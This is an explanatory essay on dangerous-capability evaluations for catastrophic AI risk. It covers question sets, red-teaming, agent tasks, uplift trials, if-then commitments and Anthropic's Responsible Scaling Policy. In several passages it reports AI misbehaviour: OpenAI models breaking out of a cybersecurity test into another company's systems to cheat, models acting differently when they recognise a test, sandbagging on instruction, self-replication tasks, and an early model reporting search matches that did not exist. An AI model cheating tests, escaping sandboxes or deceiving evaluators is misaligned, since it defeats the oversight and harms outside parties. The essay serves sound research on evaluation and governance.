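# Dangerous-capability evaluations as evidence about catastrophic AI risk

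## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and why they were built

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests were built out of concern about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or comparable economic damage. Most of them concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or a model's ability to operate without human help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to shape, reports that AI companies and government institutes have run these tests since 2023 and that decisions about releasing new models now rest partly on the results.

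### The argument before the tests

For about two decades, the case for worrying about an AI catastrophe rested mostly on reasoning. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. It turned first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He used the example to show that great intelligence need not come with humane goals. Other writers argued by analogy with the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution. Researchers also surveyed experts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and respondents put the chance that the result would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*,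 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) received responses from 352 machine-learning researchers, 21 percent of those contacted. The median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome on the order of human extinction.

Many people thought that no observation could ever count against such claims. In a June 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen called the views of AI "doomers" "non-scientific and so extreme", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. *Why They Disagree* (2025) states the premise behind this criticism, that a claim with no testable hypothesis is closer to religion than to science. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later made a more careful version of the complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a forecast of extinction by AI is a guess, because there are no past cases to count and no settled theory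 to calculate from. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction by 2100 and practiced forecasters 0.38 percent, after months of trying to persuade one another. Track records cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take something like a hundred million scored forecasts to expose a forecaster who never puts a rare event below 1 percent. Even researchers who took the danger seriously conceded part of this. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found no public case of an AI system seeking power against its designers' intentions, and most of the researchers Hadshar interviewed about their work on the problem regarded the evidence as at least somewhat speculative. But waiting for better evidence is also risky, because, as *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out, getting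 it usually means building the powerful AI in question.

The people who built dangerous-capability evaluations replaced the broad question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe with a narrower one, whether a particular model can currently do a particular thing. Anyone with the model and the test materials can check the answer. But the narrower question is also partly about a different risk. Bostrom's paperclip machine acts on a goal of its own, whereas most tests in biology, and many in cybersecurity, concern a person who misuses an obedient model. Results about misuse don't address much of the older argument about AI that pursues its own goals.

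### Capability, inclination, safeguards and risk

Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes in its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A skill can be impressive without meeting this condition. Musheno pictures the pathway as a ladder leading up to a gate. A state laboratory already has many of the rungs (staff, equipment, materials), while a novice has few. The model adds some rungs, and what matters is the gap that remains. A test therefore needs a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help.

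A dangerous-capability evaluation should detect whether a model can do things like work out why a virus culture has failed. Detecting such a capability leaves three further questions open, and public discussion often confuses them with the question of whether the model has the capability.

Toby Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 framework for evaluating extreme risks separates a model's capability from its propensity, meaning whether and when it would use a skill harmfully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that success at a task is weak evidence by itself of when a model will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. A malicious user can make a perfectly obedient model dangerous, and a model that disobeys can be too weak to hurt anybody. Capability and bad behavior sometimes occur together. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into another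 company's systems to cheat on the test.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model or theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For example, a company may train the model to refuse requests about growing viruses and add filters to block what the training misses. Evaluators measuring the model's abilities prefer to have these protections turned off, because a refusal can be mistaken for ignorance. Some therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators leave them on and try to get past them.

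Finally, risk is the likelihood of harm in the world. It depends on factors that no test of a model measures, such as whether anyone wants to grow the virus, whether they can get the materials, and whether somebody notices in time. How much a capability result should change an estimate of risk is still an unsolved question in the field (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

### Four kinds of test

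The simplest test is a question set, which is one kind of benchmark. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes combining tests into a single profile, lists it among the main existing tests. A program gives the model the questions, compares its answers with a key and reports the percentage it got right. The test is a proxy because a model that does well has knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but that knowledge does not by itself make it able to build a weapon.

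In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or security researchers play the adversary. They work with the model and adapt their approach to its answers, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. Companies use their own staff and outsiders for this before a release, and summarize the findings in a "system card" published alongside the new model. Crowds can also do red-teaming. In a 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by scientists from 13 countries. That competition tested safeguards, while a red team testing capability cares more about the quality of the model's help. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), however, teams tend to stop once harmful text appears, and they rarely check what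 the same people could have managed with an ordinary web search.

For agent tasks, evaluators give the model tools and let it work through many steps on its own, running commands, reading the results and trying again. The best-known example is run by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It collects software tasks that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to hours, runs models on them, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that industry leaders, safety organizations and policy analysts have cited the resulting graph as evidence of rapid progress. To test a dangerous ability such as cyberattack, evaluators can use the same set-up with break-ins on a practice network in place of the software tasks.

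The last kind is the controlled trial with people. It measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, with the model than with other resources. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the groups. In one such trial, cited by CSIS, 153 people attempted multi-stage laboratory work with real equipment. Random assignment lets researchers make causal claims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks and red-teaming can't show how a model affects human performance because they don't use random assignment.

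Question sets take the fewest resources, followed roughly in order by agent tasks, red-teaming and laboratory trials. A question set takes almost no resources to run again once it is written. Agent tasks take a lot of work to build, and a long run can use a lot of computing power, but evaluators can reuse them. Red-teaming takes up scarce experts' time with every new model. A laboratory trial needs recruits, space and months of work, and companies may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

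Ranking the methods by how close they come to the real harm gives a slightly different order. Question sets are furthest from it, followed by red-teaming, agent tasks and then trials. The distance also depends on the field. Attackers carry out cyberattacks entirely on computers, so an agent that breaks into a realistic copy of a network is doing very nearly what an attacker would do. The distance is greater in biology, and it varies even among trials. Access to a model made non-experts much more likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus, but the 153-person trial found no significant effect on completing the laboratory work. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the earlier edition of the 2026 survey, compares the ideal arrangement, which does not yet exist for AI models, to drug testing, where researchers run a series of increasingly realistic studies before a medicine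 reaches the market.

### How to read a result

Every score depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. Better prompts, better tools, more time or some extra training can all raise the score. A success therefore proves more than a failure, which shows only that the evaluators could not get the model to succeed with their methods in the time they had. Bengio and colleagues state in the Singapore Consensus that current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful capability. Some recent models also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the results less reliable.

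A threshold is a capability level, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards. Most companies describe theirs in words, for example as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating and deploying a biological weapon, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores show that it has reached the threshold. Others, such as xAI, tie thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues observe in the International AI Safety Report that companies' policies seldom state an acceptable probability of harm. The policies differ in this respect from risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

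A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer separate them. A low score on an easy test is reassuring, to the extent that the evaluators elicited the model's full ability. A near-perfect score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model is dangerous, so the evaluators have to build a harder test to find out.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A model may do well on a virology quiz because the questions were in its training data, or fail a hacking task because a web page did not load. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a usable standard for agent tests: high-scoring agents should be genuinely capable, and low-scoring agents should genuinely lack the capability. To know whether a test meets this standard, evaluators often have to read the step-by-step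 record of what the agent did. Even then, an ability shown in the test may not carry over to the conditions in which people would use the model.

### Who runs the tests, and with what access

The companies that build the models do much of the testing. They have the fullest access, including to the weights, the training data and versions without safeguards. They bring in outside testers partly because they have a product to sell. The private groups named most often are METR and Apollo Research. The government testers include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both formerly called AI Safety Institutes. These outside testers all need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

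Outside evaluators usually get "black-box" access, which lets them question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish two deeper levels. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the chance to train it further on the evaluator's own data. "White-box" access gives full access to the internals. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability but gives the developer more reason to fear leaks. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces and on-site testing could address most of that concern.

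Time is short as well, so evaluators mostly have to reuse the tests they already have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also have to take some things on trust. In one evaluation, METR received OpenAI's assurance that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings, rather than the results themselves.

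### The dispute

Opinion about these tests divides roughly into three groups. Supporters think the tests supplied evidence where there had been only argument, and gave governments and companies a definite basis for rules. They can point to several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Methodological critics think the tests are invalid as measures of danger. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates, for example, that current test suites are large enough to provide some evidence about common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The third group objects mainly to where the tests direct attention. Some of these critics distrusted the whole subject of catastrophic risk from the start: *Examining Popular Arguments Against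 AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who in 2023 questioned how much serious attention such worries deserved, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted the focus on problems that AI already causes. Others accept that catastrophic harms are worth testing for but object that company policies built around weapons and cyberattacks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance or fake sexual images of real people. Some critics object to both the tests' validity and their focus.

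## The case that testing turns speculation into evidence

By 2023, developers were already testing their models for racial bias, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding tests for much larger harms. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, counted a harm as extreme if it killed tens of thousands of people, did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or disrupted society about as badly as a war between states. In a 2022 survey they cite, 36 percent of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Very few existing tests covered harm on that scale.

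Shevlane and colleagues list nine abilities for developers to look for, including cyberattack, deception and help with acquiring weapons. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims. Nobody had found a way to determine what aims a future model would have, and this assumption lets evaluators start without knowing. They also call for tests of propensity, which they expect to be the hardest to build.

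Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center's evaluations group, which later became METR, tested whether the models could copy themselves to new computers and keep themselves running. The group reasoned that a company probably wouldn't build a catastrophic system on purpose. Its staff would either wrongly believe the system was safe, or know it was risky and go ahead because they expected a competitor to do something dangerous anyway. A good enough test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also ease the competitive pressure, because companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree in advance on what to do if a model passes a given test. If-then commitments rest on this idea. A manager who thinks dangerous models are decades away gives up little by signing one.

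### From a worry to a score

Nobody can directly test the worry that AI will help someone cause a pandemic, so evaluators have to turn it, in stages, into a question about one model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out these stages. It uses the "safety case", a structured argument for why a system's risk is acceptable, which comes from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation. Its worked example is cyberattack, but the same stages apply to a novice who wants expert advice on making a biological weapon.

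Evaluators begin with a threat model, in this case a person with harmful intentions and no laboratory training who turns to a chatbot for the guidance a trained biologist could give. A thought experiment can leave such details out. Bostrom's story of the paperclip machine works without explaining how the machine gets its factories. Once the details are written down, people who know the subject can dispute them. A biologist might object, for example, that novices fail because they lack practical skill and that advice wouldn't help them much. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest routes to harm, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

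The next step is to work out which capability the threat model requires. General knowledge of biology would not be enough for a model to help our novice. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) points out that a layperson might not know which questions to ask, or might lack the hands-on skill to act on a correct answer. The model would therefore have to work as a mentor, diagnosing failures and raising problems the novice hadn't noticed. Naming the capability gives the argument a necessary condition, because a model that can't do these things doesn't open this particular route.

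Evaluators can't ask novices to make a weapon, so they write harmless tasks that require the same capability. The essay describes increasingly realistic tasks: questions of fact, questions that a web search won't answer, finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure, and real laboratory work by beginners. Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution, because a claim about performance on the tasks replaces a claim about ability in the world. The substitution is valid only if the tasks are representative of the real work. Whoever makes the argument has to state that assumption separately and support it, for instance with expert opinion or a baseline experiment.

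Running the tasks produces a score that can surprise the people who wrote the tasks, in a way that a thought experiment can't surprise its author. According to the essay, the UK institute found that leading models did as well on a hard biology test as PhD students who spent an hour on each question and could look up anything online. But when FutureHouse, a start-up that builds AI for science, gave models failed laboratory procedures to diagnose, they performed far below the level of a PhD researcher. The comparison was a little unfair to the models, since only the humans could use tools. Nobody could have deduced from general principles that the models of that period would do so well on the first test and so badly on the second.

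The last stage goes from the score to a claim about the model, and then to a decision. When a model fails the tasks, developers can use what *Safety Cases* (2024) calls the "inability argument", that the model is too weak to be dangerous even with every restriction removed. For this to follow, a red team must have found the strategies an attacker would use, and must be about as good at finding them as real attackers are. Any model able to carry out those strategies must also be able to pass the tasks. The model must fail even after extra training meant to help it pass, and it must not gain the ability during use. A company that can defend all of this has a reason to release the model without expensive protections. If the model passes, the company needs a different argument, such as one based on evidence that its safeguards will hold.

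Even a sound inability argument doesn't produce an estimate of risk, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that capability tests cannot show whether protections are proportionate to the threat. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes estimating risk by breaking a scenario into measurable steps and attaching a number to each. For the novice, this would mean estimating how many people try in a year, how likely each is to succeed with and without the model, and how many people would die as a result. A test score would help estimate the chance of success, but the number of people who try would have to come from other evidence. Goemans and colleagues avoided such figures in 2024, stating their threshold in words because they thought a number would imply a rigor that nobody could yet achieve.

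So the chain contains several assumptions, and Goemans and colleagues accept that some of the claims in their template could prove false. But a person who rejects the conclusion can now say which assumption they dispute. One critic might think the tasks are unrealistic and another might think no novice would ever try, and different evidence would settle each objection.

### What supporters think the tests gain

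The British government took up the idea within months. The minister Michelle Donelan, in her foreword to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), promised to move discussion from "the speculative and philosophical, further towards the scientific and empirical". A year later, the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that "AI safety isn't sci-fi". Leung had co-written the 2023 proposal. Their response to concerns that AI might help with cyberattacks or resist human control was "let's measure that risk".

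Capability tests can provide evidence against specific claims about AI risk, which answers part of the critics' complaint that no observation could count against a prediction of catastrophe. For example, the 153-person trial could have supported the claim that a particular model gives novices substantial help in the laboratory, but it did not. Such a result counts only against a claim about one model under one set of conditions. Someone who thinks AI will eventually be able to give this help can accept every such result and wait for the next model. Their prediction can be refuted only if they say roughly when they expect success and what would count as success.

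When an AI model passes a dangerous-capability test, evaluators usually write a harder one, so the evidence may never seem strong enough to act on. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes that they start by designing a test that would be convincing, then work backward. Its example is a randomized trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each gets $50,000, a basic laboratory and about three months. Half have an AI mentor, and the others have only the internet. Experts who disagree now might agree beforehand that success in such a trial would justify very costly precautions. They would still have to decide what share of participants must succeed, and the essay leaves open whether 5 percent would be enough.

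Supporters also value tests because outsiders can repeat them. In late 2023 the UK Government noted that nobody outside the AI companies could verify the results of the companies' own evaluations. Ilott and Leung report that by its first anniversary, the government's AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It was also adding dozens of ready-made evaluations. In biology, though, the questions most relevant to a weapon are the most dangerous to publish. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest keeping some tests private so that they don't end up in training data. In practice, only a few organizations with permission to see the material can repeat such tests. Everyone else has to trust those organizations, which is still better than trusting only the developer.

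Evaluators can also track trends by running the same test on successive models. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could see models approaching a danger level before they reached it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. On its open-ended biology questions, models first overtook PhD-level experts in early 2024 and by 2025 were scoring up to 60 percent higher. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026 the institute reported that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend. The institute says that its trends report is not a forecast, and a rising score does not show when, or whether, anybody will be harmed. But these trends give officials some indication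 of pace, which they need when deciding how urgently to prepare and which the older argument gave almost no means of judging.

The last claimed benefit is that tests give officials a kind of evidence they already know how to judge. Regulators rely on tests of food, medicines, cars and airliners, and Ilott and Leung compare their studies of novices to the randomized trials used in medicine. Shevlane and colleagues wanted people with little technical knowledge to be able to understand some of the tests. There is also an argument from legitimacy. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* cites Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecast of extinction is such a belief, but a skeptic could accept that a model helps novices grow viruses without accepting any forecast.

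The UK Government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's results as a "shared evidence base" for government, industry and researchers, and as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". These statements describe aims and don't show whether the results changed any decisions. The institute does not certify models as safe, and companies decide whether to release them.

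### The evidence dilemma

Officials also have to decide when to act, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early, on thin evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in capability could make it too late to respond. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, adds that early measures can become entrenched even when they don't work.

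The 2025 edition was out of date before it appeared. Its experts finished writing on December 5, 2024. Before it was published the next month, OpenAI announced early results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, added a note calling one of the results a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach. There was still no public information about what o3 could do in the real world.

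Tests can ease the dilemma in two ways. They can supply some evidence before any harm occurs, for example about whether a model can mentor a novice. They also allow a government or company to decide in advance what result would call for action, and to act only if a test produces that result. The 2025 report says that warning systems and risk frameworks of this sort "may reduce" the dilemma.

How much evaluations reduce risk depends on who has the burden of proof. Some frameworks require safeguards once there is new evidence of danger, while others require developers to show that a model is safe before release. The difference is greatest when a test is inconclusive, because the model then stays unrestricted under the first approach but is held back under the second. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices were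 closer to the second, more cautious approach.

Tests could also become an excuse for delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped protect industry. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence about AI risks. This is an argument for more testing and against making every other precaution wait for a test to prove the danger, and I think supporters of evaluations should accept both points.

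### Which parts of the original argument the tests reach

The older argument combined several claims: that AI systems would become able to cause a catastrophe, that some of them would have aims that conflicted with human interests and would hide those aims while people could still switch the systems off, and that human institutions would fail to stop them in time. A separate argument was that people would misuse AI systems that did exactly as they were told.

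Capability tests provide direct evidence about what existing models can do. They also address much of the argument about misuse, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how well society would respond. They provide much less evidence about institutions. Shevlane and colleagues leave out what they call structural risks, which depend heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model. They describe evaluation as necessary but not sufficient, and list misplaced trust in good results among its dangers.

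The claim about aims is the hardest to test, as people who take the danger seriously have said. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real one. A capable AI system might behave well in a test because it is safe, or because it is good at hiding what it does. It might also behave well only while people have power over it, and no one can safely give up that power to find out. The systems that cause the most concern also do not exist yet, so researchers study weaker ones instead.

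Supporters reply that a model able to escape human control should first have managed simpler steps in that direction, which would serve as warning signs. In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center's evaluators asked an OpenAI model to improve the program that let it use a computer. The model searched a file, found nothing, and then summarized matches that did not exist. It was too confused to carry out a plan, so its aims were irrelevant to whether it was safe. Deceiving evaluators over a long period also takes skills that evaluators can test for, such as planning several steps ahead. As long as models lack such abilities, the argument that they are unable to cause a catastrophe applies whether the harmful aims are a user's or their own.

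This is a good reply for weak models, but it depends on abilities developing gradually enough for someone to notice. Shevlane and colleagues concede that some abilities appear only at larger scale, which makes them hard to predict from smaller models. The reply also depends on models showing their full ability even when they recognize a test. The AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Extra training on a task makes it harder for a model to hide its ability.

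The tests also stop being reassuring once models start to pass them. Success rates on the institute's simplified self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The institute had seen no model attempt to replicate without being told to, but tests are weakest as evidence of what models are inclined to do. The OpenAI models that broke out of their cybersecurity test in July 2026 did not copy themselves across the internet, but they went beyond what anyone had asked of them. This fits the prediction that smaller failures will come before larger ones, though a single case cannot establish that they always will.

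*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* suggests extending what researchers can test by training models to deceive while the stakes are still low. Researchers could then check whether their methods detect deception they know is there. They would still have no direct test of how a system behaves once people can no longer switch it off.

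## How if-then commitments work

Under an if-then commitment, a company or government decides what it will do about a dangerous capability before an evaluation finds one. The commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place." If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or stops developing it, until they are.

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* asks each developer to specify what level of capability its current protections can safely handle, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, explained it at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He discloses that he is married to the president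 of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### A model that advises on weapons

Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail, concerning a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. He cites an estimate from testimony to the US Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from its published genome. A model that advised as well as one of them would make expert help available to anyone who wanted it.

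Karnofsky calls his threshold a tripwire. A model crosses it if its advice would give a certain kind of user a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This user has a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps six months and $50,000 to spend. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage is catastrophic, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference.

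Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Neither protection is enough alone. In 2024 users could get past a model's refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and a thief who had the weights could train the refusals away. A developer that can't provide both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, because a finished model has to be stored somewhere.

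Read strictly, the storage condition forbids developers of "open" models, who publish the weights, from releasing any model past the threshold. Karnofsky sees a case for that but doesn't insist on it. Open models have large benefits, and a risk might be serious enough to justify better security at a closed company but not serious enough to justify giving up those benefits.

### From an ideal experiment to a quiz

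To apply the rule, the developer has to know how close a model is to the threshold. The most direct way to find out would be to tell capable novices to make and release a weapon, give half of them the model, and see how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each cheaper and less direct than the last.

The next best thing to the ideal experiment is a laboratory study in which novices attempt the hardest parts of the work with something harmless, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. The 153-person trial was roughly this kind of study.

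Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI model and let only some of the novices message the expert while they work. This shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, although it doesn't measure any actual model. Researchers can also turn the conversations into quick automated tests. The study checks the threat model too, because if novices fail even with an expert on call, a model that is only as good as an expert is unlikely to change much.

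Simple question sets are the least demanding tests, and they were the most common in 2024. A model that does badly on one is very unlikely to be able to mentor a novice. Once models do well, the developer has to move to a more demanding test.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) paired each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so, and proposed preparing these tests in advance. For the weapons threshold, the model would have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent for this kind of test. In that experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

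A model that passed a limit eval might still be unable to do much harm, but developers would have no practical way left to show that. Karnofsky thinks they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. Test designers can also use the limit eval to develop cheaper tests, made up of tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could pass the limit eval.

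### Which capabilities deserve a threshold

The same paper suggests criteria for choosing thresholds. The capability should be one that has a plausible threat model and could arrive fairly soon. The safeguards should be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. The potential damage should be very high. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of costing more than $10 billion.

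If-then commitments are for harms where waiting to learn from the first few cases would be too dangerous. This rules out some real harms. AI could make fraud much easier, for example, but early losses would probably lead banks to spend more on detecting it before the total grew too large. Karnofsky says in the primer that if-then commitments fit poorly with risks that build up over many small incidents.

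He ended up with six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a novice through making a basic weapon, and raising a moderately funded state program to the level of the world's best experts. Two concern cyberattacks: raising a state's hacking operations to the top tier, and finding software vulnerabilities much faster. The other two are a dramatic fall in the cost of persuading people and the automation of AI research.

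Karnofsky is less sure about the cyber thresholds than about some of the others. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and reaching tens of billions a year would take many such attacks, with defenders unable to catch up. For persuasion, even the right safeguard is unclear. If companies forbid political persuasion, only people willing to break the rules will benefit from the capability, so it might be better to let everyone use it.

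### One rule for people who disagree

Karnofsky's central claim is that people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it very late, or never, can accept the same rule. The first group thinks the rule will bring in important safeguards soon, while the second thinks it will require little beyond running the tests. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, says more bluntly in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that people who think the dangers are far away or nonsense "shouldn't be upset".

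How well an if-then commitment works depends on the test. Suppose that strong safeguards for a new model cost 100 units and a perfect test costs 3. A skeptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and a worried planner thinks there is a 60 percent chance. If every model must have safeguards, both expect to pay 100. Under an if-then rule, they pay for the test, and for safeguards only if the model turns out to be dangerous. The skeptic expects to pay 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 8, and the planner 3 + 0.60 × 100 = 63. Both prefer the if-then rule, and the planner gives up no protection, because every dangerous model still gets safeguards.

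Now suppose the test also wrongly flags half of all harmless models. The skeptic thinks the model is 95 percent likely to be harmless, so false alarms add 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5 to the expected cost, which rises to 55.5. That is still less than 100, but most of it now comes from unnecessary safeguards on harmless models. The planner's expected cost rises by less, from 63 to 83.

Missed dangers matter much more to the planner. Suppose the test raises no false alarms but misses one dangerous model in five, and that an unprotected dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm. The planner's expected total is then 171, made up of 3 for testing, 48 for safeguards and 120 for harm. Putting safeguards on every model would give a lower total. The skeptic's total is 17. So the compromise depends on the test's accuracy, and the two sides worry about opposite errors.

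This makes it hard to decide how cautious a test should be. Because a model can gain ability between tests, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the "then" part takes effect when tests suggest the threshold is near, before the model has clearly reached it. A larger buffer means fewer missed dangers and more false alarms, so it reassures the planner but is worse for the skeptic. A second, more careful look at flagged models would help. If it adds a loss of 10 and is always right, the skeptic's expected loss in the false-alarm example falls from 55.5 to about 13. But a company keen to release a product could also use the second look to explain away an inconvenient result.

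Some people worried about catastrophic AI risk wanted an immediate pause in AI development rather than a conditional one. *RSPs are pauses done right* was written to persuade them. It argued that calls for a pause were nebulous, and that a rule allowing companies to train larger models only when evaluations permit it was a concrete first step.

### The first company frameworks

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR published its own text, and thanked METR for its advice. The policy covers catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels. A chess program is ASL-1. Anthropic placed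 Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much.

A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passes half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of the ability to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls the company's commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

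Anthropic defined its buffer in terms of "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvement in methods. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the level at which the real danger began. For example, if the danger starts at 60 units, the tests should trigger at 10. A model at just under 10 would not trigger them and would be tested again at just under 40, which is still below 60. Better prompts and tools can also improve a model without a new training run, so Anthropic planned to test every three months as well.

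If a test triggered and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise training would stay on hold until the company had defined the next level and put the required security in place. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

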